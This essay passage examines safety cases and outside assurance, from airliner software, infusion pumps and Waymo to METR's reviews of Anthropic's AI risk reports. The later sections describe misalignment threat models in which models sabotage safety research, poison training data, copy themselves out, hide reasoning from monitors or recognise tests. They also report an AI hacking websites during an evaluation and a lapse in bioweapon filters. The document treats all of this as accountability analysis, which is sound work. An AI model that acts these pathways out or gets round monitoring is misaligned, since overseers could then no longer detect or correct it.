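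Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to software that failed to meet its written requirements. The DO-178C software standard can't be the only reason for this good record, because airlines also have trained pilots, backup systems, cautious designs and a long tradition of investigating accidents and fixing their causes. No one has run a controlled comparison of aircraft built with and without the standard, so how much it contributes is unknown.

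Software can also be unsafe because it correctly follows bad requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control function that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down after the sensor gave false readings. The software met its requirements, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A safety case would have stated that assumption separately, and a pilot could have disputed it. However, the Nimrod's safety case also contained false statements that people could have disputed but didn't.

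### Infusion pumps and device master files

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, some involving deaths. FDA (2014) says that later analyses found many design problems that manufacturers could have corrected while checking their designs.

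The FDA therefore asked manufacturers to include an assurance case when they apply to sell a pump. It published a draft of the request in April 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. By the agency's definition, the case must show that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use in its intended setting (quoted in Chapman, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, 2015). The amount of argument should depend on how risky and complex the pump is and how familiar the hazards are.

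To argue that an infusion pump protects patients from air in the tube, a manufacturer might describe the sensor that detects bubbles, give test results for bubbles of different sizes, and show that nurses respond correctly to the alarm. Each pump needs its own safety case, according to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014). If a manufacturer changes an old pump that never had a safety case, the agency recommends writing one at that point.

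It is hard to tell how much this helped. Recalls continued. The American manufacturer BD recalled its Alaris pumps in 2020 because of software faults and did not get clearance for an updated version until 2023. But the Alaris had been on sale for years before the agency asked for assurance cases, so its faults are weak evidence that assurance cases don't work. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* explains that the agency asked for more detailed engineering information at the same time, so a fall in the number of reports would also be weak evidence that assurance cases helped.

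The FDA also has a way for suppliers to keep secrets from their own customers, which is very close to what the X-ray company needs. A firm that makes a plastic, a component or a piece of software can put its confidential details in a device master file and send it directly to the agency. Suppose the X-ray company had built its product on another firm's image model. The process would work like this:

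1. The model's supplier sends the agency a master file describing the training data, the design and the test results.
2. The supplier gives the X-ray company a letter that allows the agency to consult the file for the company's application.
3. The X-ray company includes the letter in its application, along with its own evidence about the complete product.
4. The agency's reviewers read both. If they find a problem in the master file, they send the details to the supplier and tell the X-ray company only that the file has a problem.

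The agency reads a master file only when an application refers to it, and it decides whether the evidence is good enough for that particular product. It does not approve master files on their own. Judging each product separately is sensible because a model that sorts routine scans well might be unsuitable for an emergency department. The supplier must tell its customers about any change to the file that could affect their products.

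This arrangement needs no cryptography, and reviewers can ask questions nobody foresaw. It works because the agency can refuse the application and suppliers trust it to keep their secrets. The hospital still sees none of the supplier's evidence and learns only that the agency allowed the product onto the market. That is much less specific than a signed statement that version 3.1 misses at most 2% of urgent scans. The supplier could give a private assessor the same kind of file, but the assessor would have no power to keep the product off the market if the supplier left something out.

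### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest of these products to modern AI, because they use learned models in places their developers don't control. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for them and an independent assessment. It has long lists of things the case should cover, such as unusual road users, worn sensors and misbehaving passengers. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a company has to argue for its own definition of "safe enough".

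Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a paper in 2023 explaining how it builds its safety case. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the design of the vehicle and its software, from how the car behaves in traffic, or from running the service, as when a passenger leaves a door open. The paper does not include all the evidence, so an outsider can check whether the structure makes sense but not whether the car meets each requirement.

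Waymo has also paid TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to audit its work with the emergency services and its remote assistance programme, in which staff send advice to cars in ambiguous situations. How useful these audits are depends on what the auditors examined. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. A city that wants to rely on an audit of remote assistance should ask whether the auditors watched staff deal with real requests.

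The crash data are more convincing because companies have to report crashes to the US government. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers calculated that the cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had to estimate the human rate, partly because people do not report every crash, but only a very large error would cancel out a 90% difference.

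Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a similar claim about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower, Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death, or more if any occurred. The 127 million miles also came from many versions of the software, so they are better evidence about how well Waymo manages its fleet than about the current version.

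A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. This happened too rarely to have much effect on the injury figures, but a parent would want the safety case to cover it. A school district in Texas helped to find the fault by recording violations with cameras on its buses.

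### Comparison with general-purpose AI

| | Airliner software | Infusion pumps | Self-driving taxis | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Decades of accident reports | A fairly short list, such as overdoses and air in the tube | Many known from human driving, with some new ones | Developers discover some only after training |
| Fixed versions | Changes need approval | Significant changes need a new application | Frequent updates | Frequent updates, and customers add their own tools and instructions |
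| Failure data | Investigators study every serious accident | Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries | Companies report crashes, and some publish mileage | No common count of uses or of harm |
| Regulator's access | Can inspect designs and test records | Can read the application and the master files | Receives crash reports but does not approve designs in advance | In the United States, no regulator has to approve a model before release |

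Developers and governments could change some of the entries in the last column. A developer could keep a version fixed for customers who need it and count serious incidents per million uses, as Waymo counts crashes per million miles. A government could let an agency see confidential files. The hazards are harder to address because nobody has a list of everything people might do with a general-purpose model. The X-ray software has a single task and is more like an infusion pump, so a hospital can reasonably expect its safety case to be about as specific as a pump's.

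These advantages are not enough without careful work. The Nimrod had a well-understood hazard (fuel near a hot surface), a design that changed only a few times in decades, years of leak records and a ministry that could inspect anything it wanted. Its safety case still failed because people did not use these advantages.

These case reports can't show how often safety cases work. An accident that kills 14 people leads to a two-year inquiry, but if a safety case prompts an engineer to move a pipe, nobody hears about the fire this prevented. Good outcomes are just as hard to interpret, because Waymo might have had the same crash rate if its engineers had run the same tests without writing a safety case.

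Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call published accounts of successful big projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They also point out that a company could spend the money for writing a safety case on other safety work, so a fair test would compare the safety case with the best alternative use of that money.

The reports suggest faults to look for in safety cases, such as false descriptions of the equipment, unresolved hazards and unread documents. To find out how common those faults are, researchers would need a sample chosen without knowing which systems later had accidents, but few companies publish their safety cases.

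## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception. Since October 2025 it has published four risk reports assessing how large the severe risks from its models are. Each supports a top claim with subclaims and evidence, much like a safety case. Anthropic withholds some of the evidence from the public versions but has shown much of what it withholds to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and publishes its own reviews.

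| Report | Top claim | Main subclaims | Key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The model is unreliable at long tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Tests of ability, an audit of its behaviour, and experience from public use |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, for Opus 4.6 | Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, tests found none, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them, and it has limited ability to plan in secret | Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring, and a staff survey |
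| February 2026, section on automated research | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development is very low | Claude cannot yet fully automate research in any field | A staff survey |
| August 2026 | The risks from misalignment and from automated research are low | Eight numbered claims about misalignment | Tests, monitoring records, and experience with earlier models |

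Like "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs, "low" and "very low" may mean different things to different readers.

### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice in case its safety policy later required one. The report concerns misalignment, here meaning that a model acts on aims its developers would not accept. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

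According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing weak work on safety research, poisoning the training data of a future model or copying itself to computers outside the company. The three subclaims in the table apply to all nine. Two of the subclaims are inability arguments. If Opus 4 makes clear mistakes on tasks that take more than tens of minutes, and leaves traces when it tries to hide something, it could not do much sabotage even if it wanted to.

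METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic had cited the success of simple jailbreaks on Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, since a model can be easy to fool and still be good at long tasks. METR's main worry was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing any of it where a monitor could read it. METR thought this was unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models.

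### How METR grades a claim

For each main claim, METR answers three questions. Did Anthropic explain the evidence clearly, without leaving out something it could easily have added? Does the reasoning support the claim? And does METR itself believe the claim, given this evidence and any from elsewhere?

It helps to keep the last question separate. An assessor might believe that the X-ray software misses at most 2% of urgent scans because five other hospitals have counted their misses, but also think that the company's own test, with its 60 portable scans, is far too weak to support the claim. The hospital couldn't learn this from a single verdict of "agree".

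In the pilot, METR worked roughly as follows:

1. It received the full report, a draft review by Anthropic's own Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour.
2. It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on.
3. It followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. Among other things, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower about the report.
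4. It graded each claim and listed its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is severe enough to make METR reject the conclusion.
5. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR revised its review.

An earlier version of the review contained six significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version has three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic fixed some of the problems and METR found some new ones. This exchange improves the report, but the public grades are then for a document that the reviewer helped correct.

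The grades in the pilot review and in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, add up like this:

| | Pilot | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Significant problems with the reasoning | 3 | 7 |
| Significant problems with the information | 3 | 0 |
| METR agrees | 14 | 10 |
| METR mostly agrees | 2 | 4 |
| METR is uncertain | 0 | 1 |

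Anthropic presented its evidence more clearly the second time, but METR found more fault with the reasoning. A safety argument for the model may have become harder to make, though different reviewers or stricter standards could also explain the change. METR did not publish separate grades from two people working independently, so readers cannot tell how much the grades depend on who gave them. In the three safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied, two careful reviewers mostly marked different faults.

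### Claude Opus 4.6

METR was uncertain about only one of Anthropic's claims, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR agreed with Anthropic that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but this finding is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden such goals from the testers.

METR doubted the tests partly because it expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The tests had also missed some misaligned behaviour seen inside and outside the company. These examples were not severe, but they suggested that there could be others. METR added that Anthropic never specified how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way, before this counted as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold,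 Anthropic can describe almost any result as reassuring.

METR's other major objection was that little evidence put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail at, so that somebody could check the predictions.

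Anthropic also argued from Opus 4.6's similarity to Opus 4.5, as the X-ray company might argue that version 3.1 must be safe because version 3.0 was. METR had confidential information about how the two models differed in scale and training. It thought the differences might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A board or a client would need a review finished before the release, which might have been less favourable.

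METR also found that Anthropic had left out one of the conditions for applying the report to future models. Anthropic had argued, in part, that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies. METR pointed out that this argument would be much weaker if another major developer began using Claude at scale with poorer safeguards, so Anthropic should have listed having no such customer as a condition.

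### Four tests for a redaction

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for removing text: it could help someone misuse a model, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. It asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR used four tests, and used them again for Opus 4.6:

| Test | Question | Result for Opus 4.6 |
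|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked in a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons accurate? | Mostly. Anthropic labelled four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons" |
| Balance | Does the company's interest outweigh the public's? | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have published part of one at little cost |
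| Materiality | Do the redactions matter to any of METR's disagreements? | The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions |

METR had small corrections to the labels. One of the four passages labeled "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the passage labeled public safety also concerned the security of Anthropic's operations.

Clients should care most about whether redactions are material. The X-ray company could black out half of its safety case without harming the hospital if that half described how it cleans images, but removing a single sentence about portable scanners would matter far more. The hospital needs an assessor who has read both versions to tell it which kind of redaction was made. In the pilot, the material redactions METR found were estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 and details of how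 it differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared them with the reviewers.

The tests apply only to text that somebody wrote and then removed. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6 in private, and METR did not check whether those answers belonged in the report. Some of the answers affected METR's review. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to estimate whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, and it disclosed to METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. People had then done a basic check of those tasks, so METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

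In another private answer, Anthropic admitted problems with an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 can complete a secret side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the report had suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

A company can also redact a whole section. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as redacted.

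### The survey in the February report

The February 2026 report covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low, and relied heavily on a survey of its staff about how they used the model.

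METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also miscounted, treating one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount probably matters less than the sample size. In an invented example, 16 people receive a survey, 15 answer "no" and one leaves the question blank. Even if those 15 were a random sample, up to 18% of all staff might answer "yes", at 95% confidence. Counting the blank as a "no" lowers that limit to 17%. Both figures describe what staff believe, and staff may be wrong about what the model can do.

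METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on a model that could fully automate research. A model that only made researchers much faster could contribute to the same danger sooner.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic got wrong before an outsider checked it, which they could not see in the pilot. In the updated review, METR found no specific redactions to judge in this section.

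### The eight claims of August 2026

The 186-page August report covers models up to 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into a kind that it already knows about, an unknown kind that would appear in many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers the chance *P* that it exists, the harm *H* it would do if nobody intervened, and the share *U* of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The total is:

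$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Anthropic does not put numbers into the formula. It makes eight claims, most of which are about one or more of these terms:

| Claim | Main support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without anyone noticing | In tests, they are poor at reasoning and acting covertly | A model that could do this might also hide it in tests |
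| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Bad behaviour so far mostly seems to come from trying to complete a task | Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Similar earlier models showed none | Depends on claim 1 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations is low | Models would have to get too many steps right | Rare behaviour is easier to miss |
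| 5. Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and monitoring would catch one | Monitoring has missed large problems before |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown, widespread misalignment | Anthropic relies more on this being unlikely in the first place | If it were widespread and unknown, monitoring would already have failed |
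| 7. Eight pathways to catastrophe cover the important risks | Anthropic looked for others | Nobody can list every surprise |
| 8. The risk of somebody deliberately building in misalignment is low | It is hard to do undetected, and few people would have a motive | The argument about motive is partly a guess |

The argument depends heavily on claim 1, because Anthropic often treats a lack of recorded bad behaviour as evidence that none occurred. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 did.

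A small doubt about one claim can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of severe misalignment and safeguards would fail to stop 10% of the harm. The product of *P* and *U* is then 0.001. If claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 20% and 90%, which gives 0.18. Someone who is 95% sure of claim 1 should use 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.18, or about 0.01, which is ten times the risk if claim 1 were certain. Anthropic seems to have allowed for something like this. Its claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

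Claim 5 also depends on whether monitoring failures share a cause. If a model makes ten harmful attempts and monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. But if whatever hides one attempt hides them all, the chance is only 30%.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the conclusions are probably right for current models but that the arguments for them are often weak. His best evidence against relying on the company to notice problems comes from an evaluation in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

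He also objects to claim 7. Anthropic listed eight dangers and prepared for each, so its good preparation for those eight is weak evidence of how well it is prepared for a ninth. AMLAS requires verification data to be kept from the developers for the same reason.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic also disclosed in August that one of its safeguards had been off for some users. The safeguard uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors, roughly 400,000 a day, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

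The February report came out while the filters were off. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

The gap is an undercutting defeater. It does not show that anyone used Claude to work on a weapon, but it removes support for a claim that the filters would have stopped them. Tests of a filter show how many dangerous requests it catches when it runs. Suppose it misses a share *m* of these, and a share *s* of dangerous requests never reach it. The share that gets through is:

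$$s + (1-s)\,m$$

If the filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and another 2% bypass it, about 3% get through. Reducing the filter's misses to 0.1% would still let about 2.1% through. Better filter tests would not have revealed the problem, because nobody tested whether the filter was switched on everywhere.

The average may also be misleading. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want a weapon, which makes the gap less dangerous than its size suggests. But someone who discovered the gap could have sent every dangerous request through it, making *s* 100% for that person.

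The X-ray case has the same weak point in its subclaim that staff run every chest scan through the software. The hospital can check this by comparing the number of scans its machines took with the number the software processed. An AI company could compare conversations with filter records in the same way, or test every route daily by sending a harmless request that the filter should block. A safety case that relies on a safeguard should include the results of such checks alongside the safeguard's test score.

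METR's February review covered automated research, so it did not check the filters. A client told that outsiders reviewed a risk report should ask which sections they reviewed.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to share their evidence and conclusions with the public. The company had also signed a White House accord that promised outside evaluation.

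EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides whether something belongs in one.

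Neither announcement settles who should pay for such work in the long run. METR's longstanding policy is to take no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a fee from Anthropic to keep operating. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

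Anthropic also has to trust METR with its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its models by codenames. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

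Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two documents on automated research. For the first, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A disagreement about such a threshold can matter more than one about the current risk, because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

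The blogger Mowshowitz reports that models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement. He gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2 on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the question METR had found missing in February. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its broad conclusions about risk freely. It had also kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence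 it could and could not discuss.

A reader could largely ignore the five redacted passages on Opus 4.6, but in this assessment has to trust METR for much of the reasoning. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. The public can't check whether another expert would have interpreted the same evidence differently.

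METR describes Anthropic's right to redact here as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than predefined categories. A hospital negotiating such an arrangement should want the assessor, or someone both sides trust, to decide disputed redactions. At least, the assessor should be free to report how much was redacted and whether it matters, as METR did.

### Is METR independent enough?

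*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

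Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. METR has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners or decide what they may tell the public, and the regulator that employs them can penalise the bank. METR can publish criticism, and people would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement. That gives Anthropic some reason to continue it, but much less than a law would.

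The reviews are some evidence that METR is willing to criticise. It published an embarrassing counting error, rejected the February evidence as inadequate and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best material from its assessment. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in the pilot, the Opus 4.6 review and both reviews of automated research. This could be because the ratings were accurate, or because METR is tough on details but reluctant to reject a conclusion.

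METR's work has only some of the protections that the Gujarat trial introduced. Its funding avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic chose METR, and no second group has repeated the work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, could have requested its own outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, did not. A second team with the same documents could regrade a random sample of claims without seeing METR's grades.

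### Accenture's role

Anthropic's other large arrangement raises a more serious conflict of interest. In September 2026, it announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would also evaluate its models from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards and trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

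Accenture also sells services built on Claude. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging finding by Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Claude, but it has a clear commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

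Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which METR may know less about, and has far more staff. A client could reasonably use Accenture's technical results, especially if others can repeat them. Accenture's judgement that a risk is acceptable deserves more caution. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also evaluates Anthropic's models.

### Other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could act without authorisation. METR wrote the report itself instead of grading the companies' arguments. This approach lets an assessor ask every company the same questions and prevents the companies from steering attention towards risks they have already handled. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had removed information important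 to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI has let METR test models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had tested some of Anthropic's systems in a similar exercise in March and also found new weaknesses. These projects produce strong evidence about particular safeguards, but they do not show whether a company's whole argument is sound.

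METR's list of publications up to early November 2026 includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no reviews of comparable reports by Google, Meta or OpenAI. In 2025, Google and OpenAI mostly published their risk findings in documents for individual model releases. Anthropic's August report also covered models the company used only internally, which a document written for a release could easily leave out.

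Anthropic's record looks worse in some ways because outsiders can see more of it. The public knows about the missing filters because Anthropic disclosed them. Without similar reports from other companies, outsiders can't tell whether those companies' filters covered every user.

### How much assurance the reviews give

In 2026, AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in the test of Google's Gemini model, published a scale of four assurance levels for AI audits. A level 1 audit lasts a limited time and covers particular systems. At level 4, auditors continuously verify a company's practices and can do this even if the company tries to deceive them.

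On this scale, METR's reviews of the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports probably belong at level 1. They were time-limited, concerned particular models, and relied on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. METR checked whether the answers made sense but often could not check whether they were true. The February review was similar and covered a single section.

The work inside Anthropic goes further than reading a report, because someone who can use the company's own tools and talk to its staff is more likely to notice a missing filter. If the access continues for years and covers training and decisions as well as finished models, it should qualify for a higher level. It is still far from level 4, because Anthropic controls the equipment, could end the access and decides which redactions the terms allow. With signed records from secure enclaves, reviewers might not have to take some test results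 on trust, but they would still have to trust that Anthropic had disclosed everything relevant.

Accenture's work is too new to assess. The $1 billion commitments show how much the two companies plan to spend, but a client would need to know what Faculty's evaluators can see, what they can publish and who can overrule them.

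## What clients ask for and reward

An outside review takes money and time, and the developer has to give up some secrecy, so most developers will commission one only if clients reward it. Economists have worked out when clients should reward a review, but studies of earlier certificates suggest that clients often reward something else.

### When attestation pays

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how better products can disappear from a market when clients cannot judge quality. Suppose three vendors sell X-ray software worth £100,000, £60,000 and £20,000 to a hospital that can't tell the products apart. The hospital will pay no more than their average value, £60,000. If the best product costs £70,000 to supply, its vendor leaves the market. The other two are worth £40,000 on average, so if the middle product costs £42,000 to supply, its vendor leaves too, and the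 hospital can buy only the worst.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this need not happen if vendors can prove their quality for free. The best vendor does so and gets 100 instead of 60. The hospital will then pay only 40 to a vendor that stays silent, so the middle vendor also proves its quality and gets 60. Only the worst vendor then stays silent, so the hospital can infer its quality.

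Attestation costs money, and in 1982 Boyan Jovanovic studied what happens when disclosure has a cost. The table shows what each vendor receives after paying for any attestation.

| Cost of attestation | Best vendor | Middle vendor | Worst vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attests, keeps 100 | Attests, keeps 60 | Silent, gets 20 |
| 10 | Attests, keeps 90 | Attests, keeps 50 | Silent, gets 20 |
| 30 | Attests, keeps 70 | Silent, gets 40 | Silent, gets 40 |
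| Any cost, but every applicant passes | Silent, gets 60 | Silent, gets 60 | Silent, gets 60 |

If disclosure costs 10, the middle vendor discloses, because it keeps 50 instead of the 40 it would get by staying silent alongside the worst vendor. If disclosure costs 30, the middle vendor would keep only 30, so it stays silent, and the worst vendor is paid twice what its product is worth.

The result at 30 depends on how the hospital treats vendors without an attestation. If it assumes that any such vendor is the worst and offers 20, the middle vendor does better by paying for attestation and keeping 30. A hospital that is openly suspicious of vendors without attestations can therefore get more evidence without making attestation cheaper.

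Clients can also make attestation cheaper by sharing it. An assessment that costs the X-ray company £40,000 works out at £1,000 per sale if all 40 of its hospitals accept the same report. If each hospital insists on its own assessment, the company pays £40,000 per sale, and even an excellent vendor may refuse.

In the last row, an attestation gives the hospital no information, so the hospital should pay nothing extra for it and vendors should stop buying it. In practice, vendors have kept buying weak certificates for years.

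### Website trust seals

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with the results of automated tests by the firm SiteAdvisor. The tests gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

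A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had it. The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is about −0.38 for the seal, compared with 0.5 for a good X-ray test, so a careful shopper should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying the seal.

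TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year, and only when it certified a site. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and that none of 3,416 user complaints led it to require a change. Its terms prohibited users from relying on the seal.

The first members were well-known, reputable companies. None of the 61 sites that had the seal in July 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so worse companies could profit for years from the reputation the early members had built.

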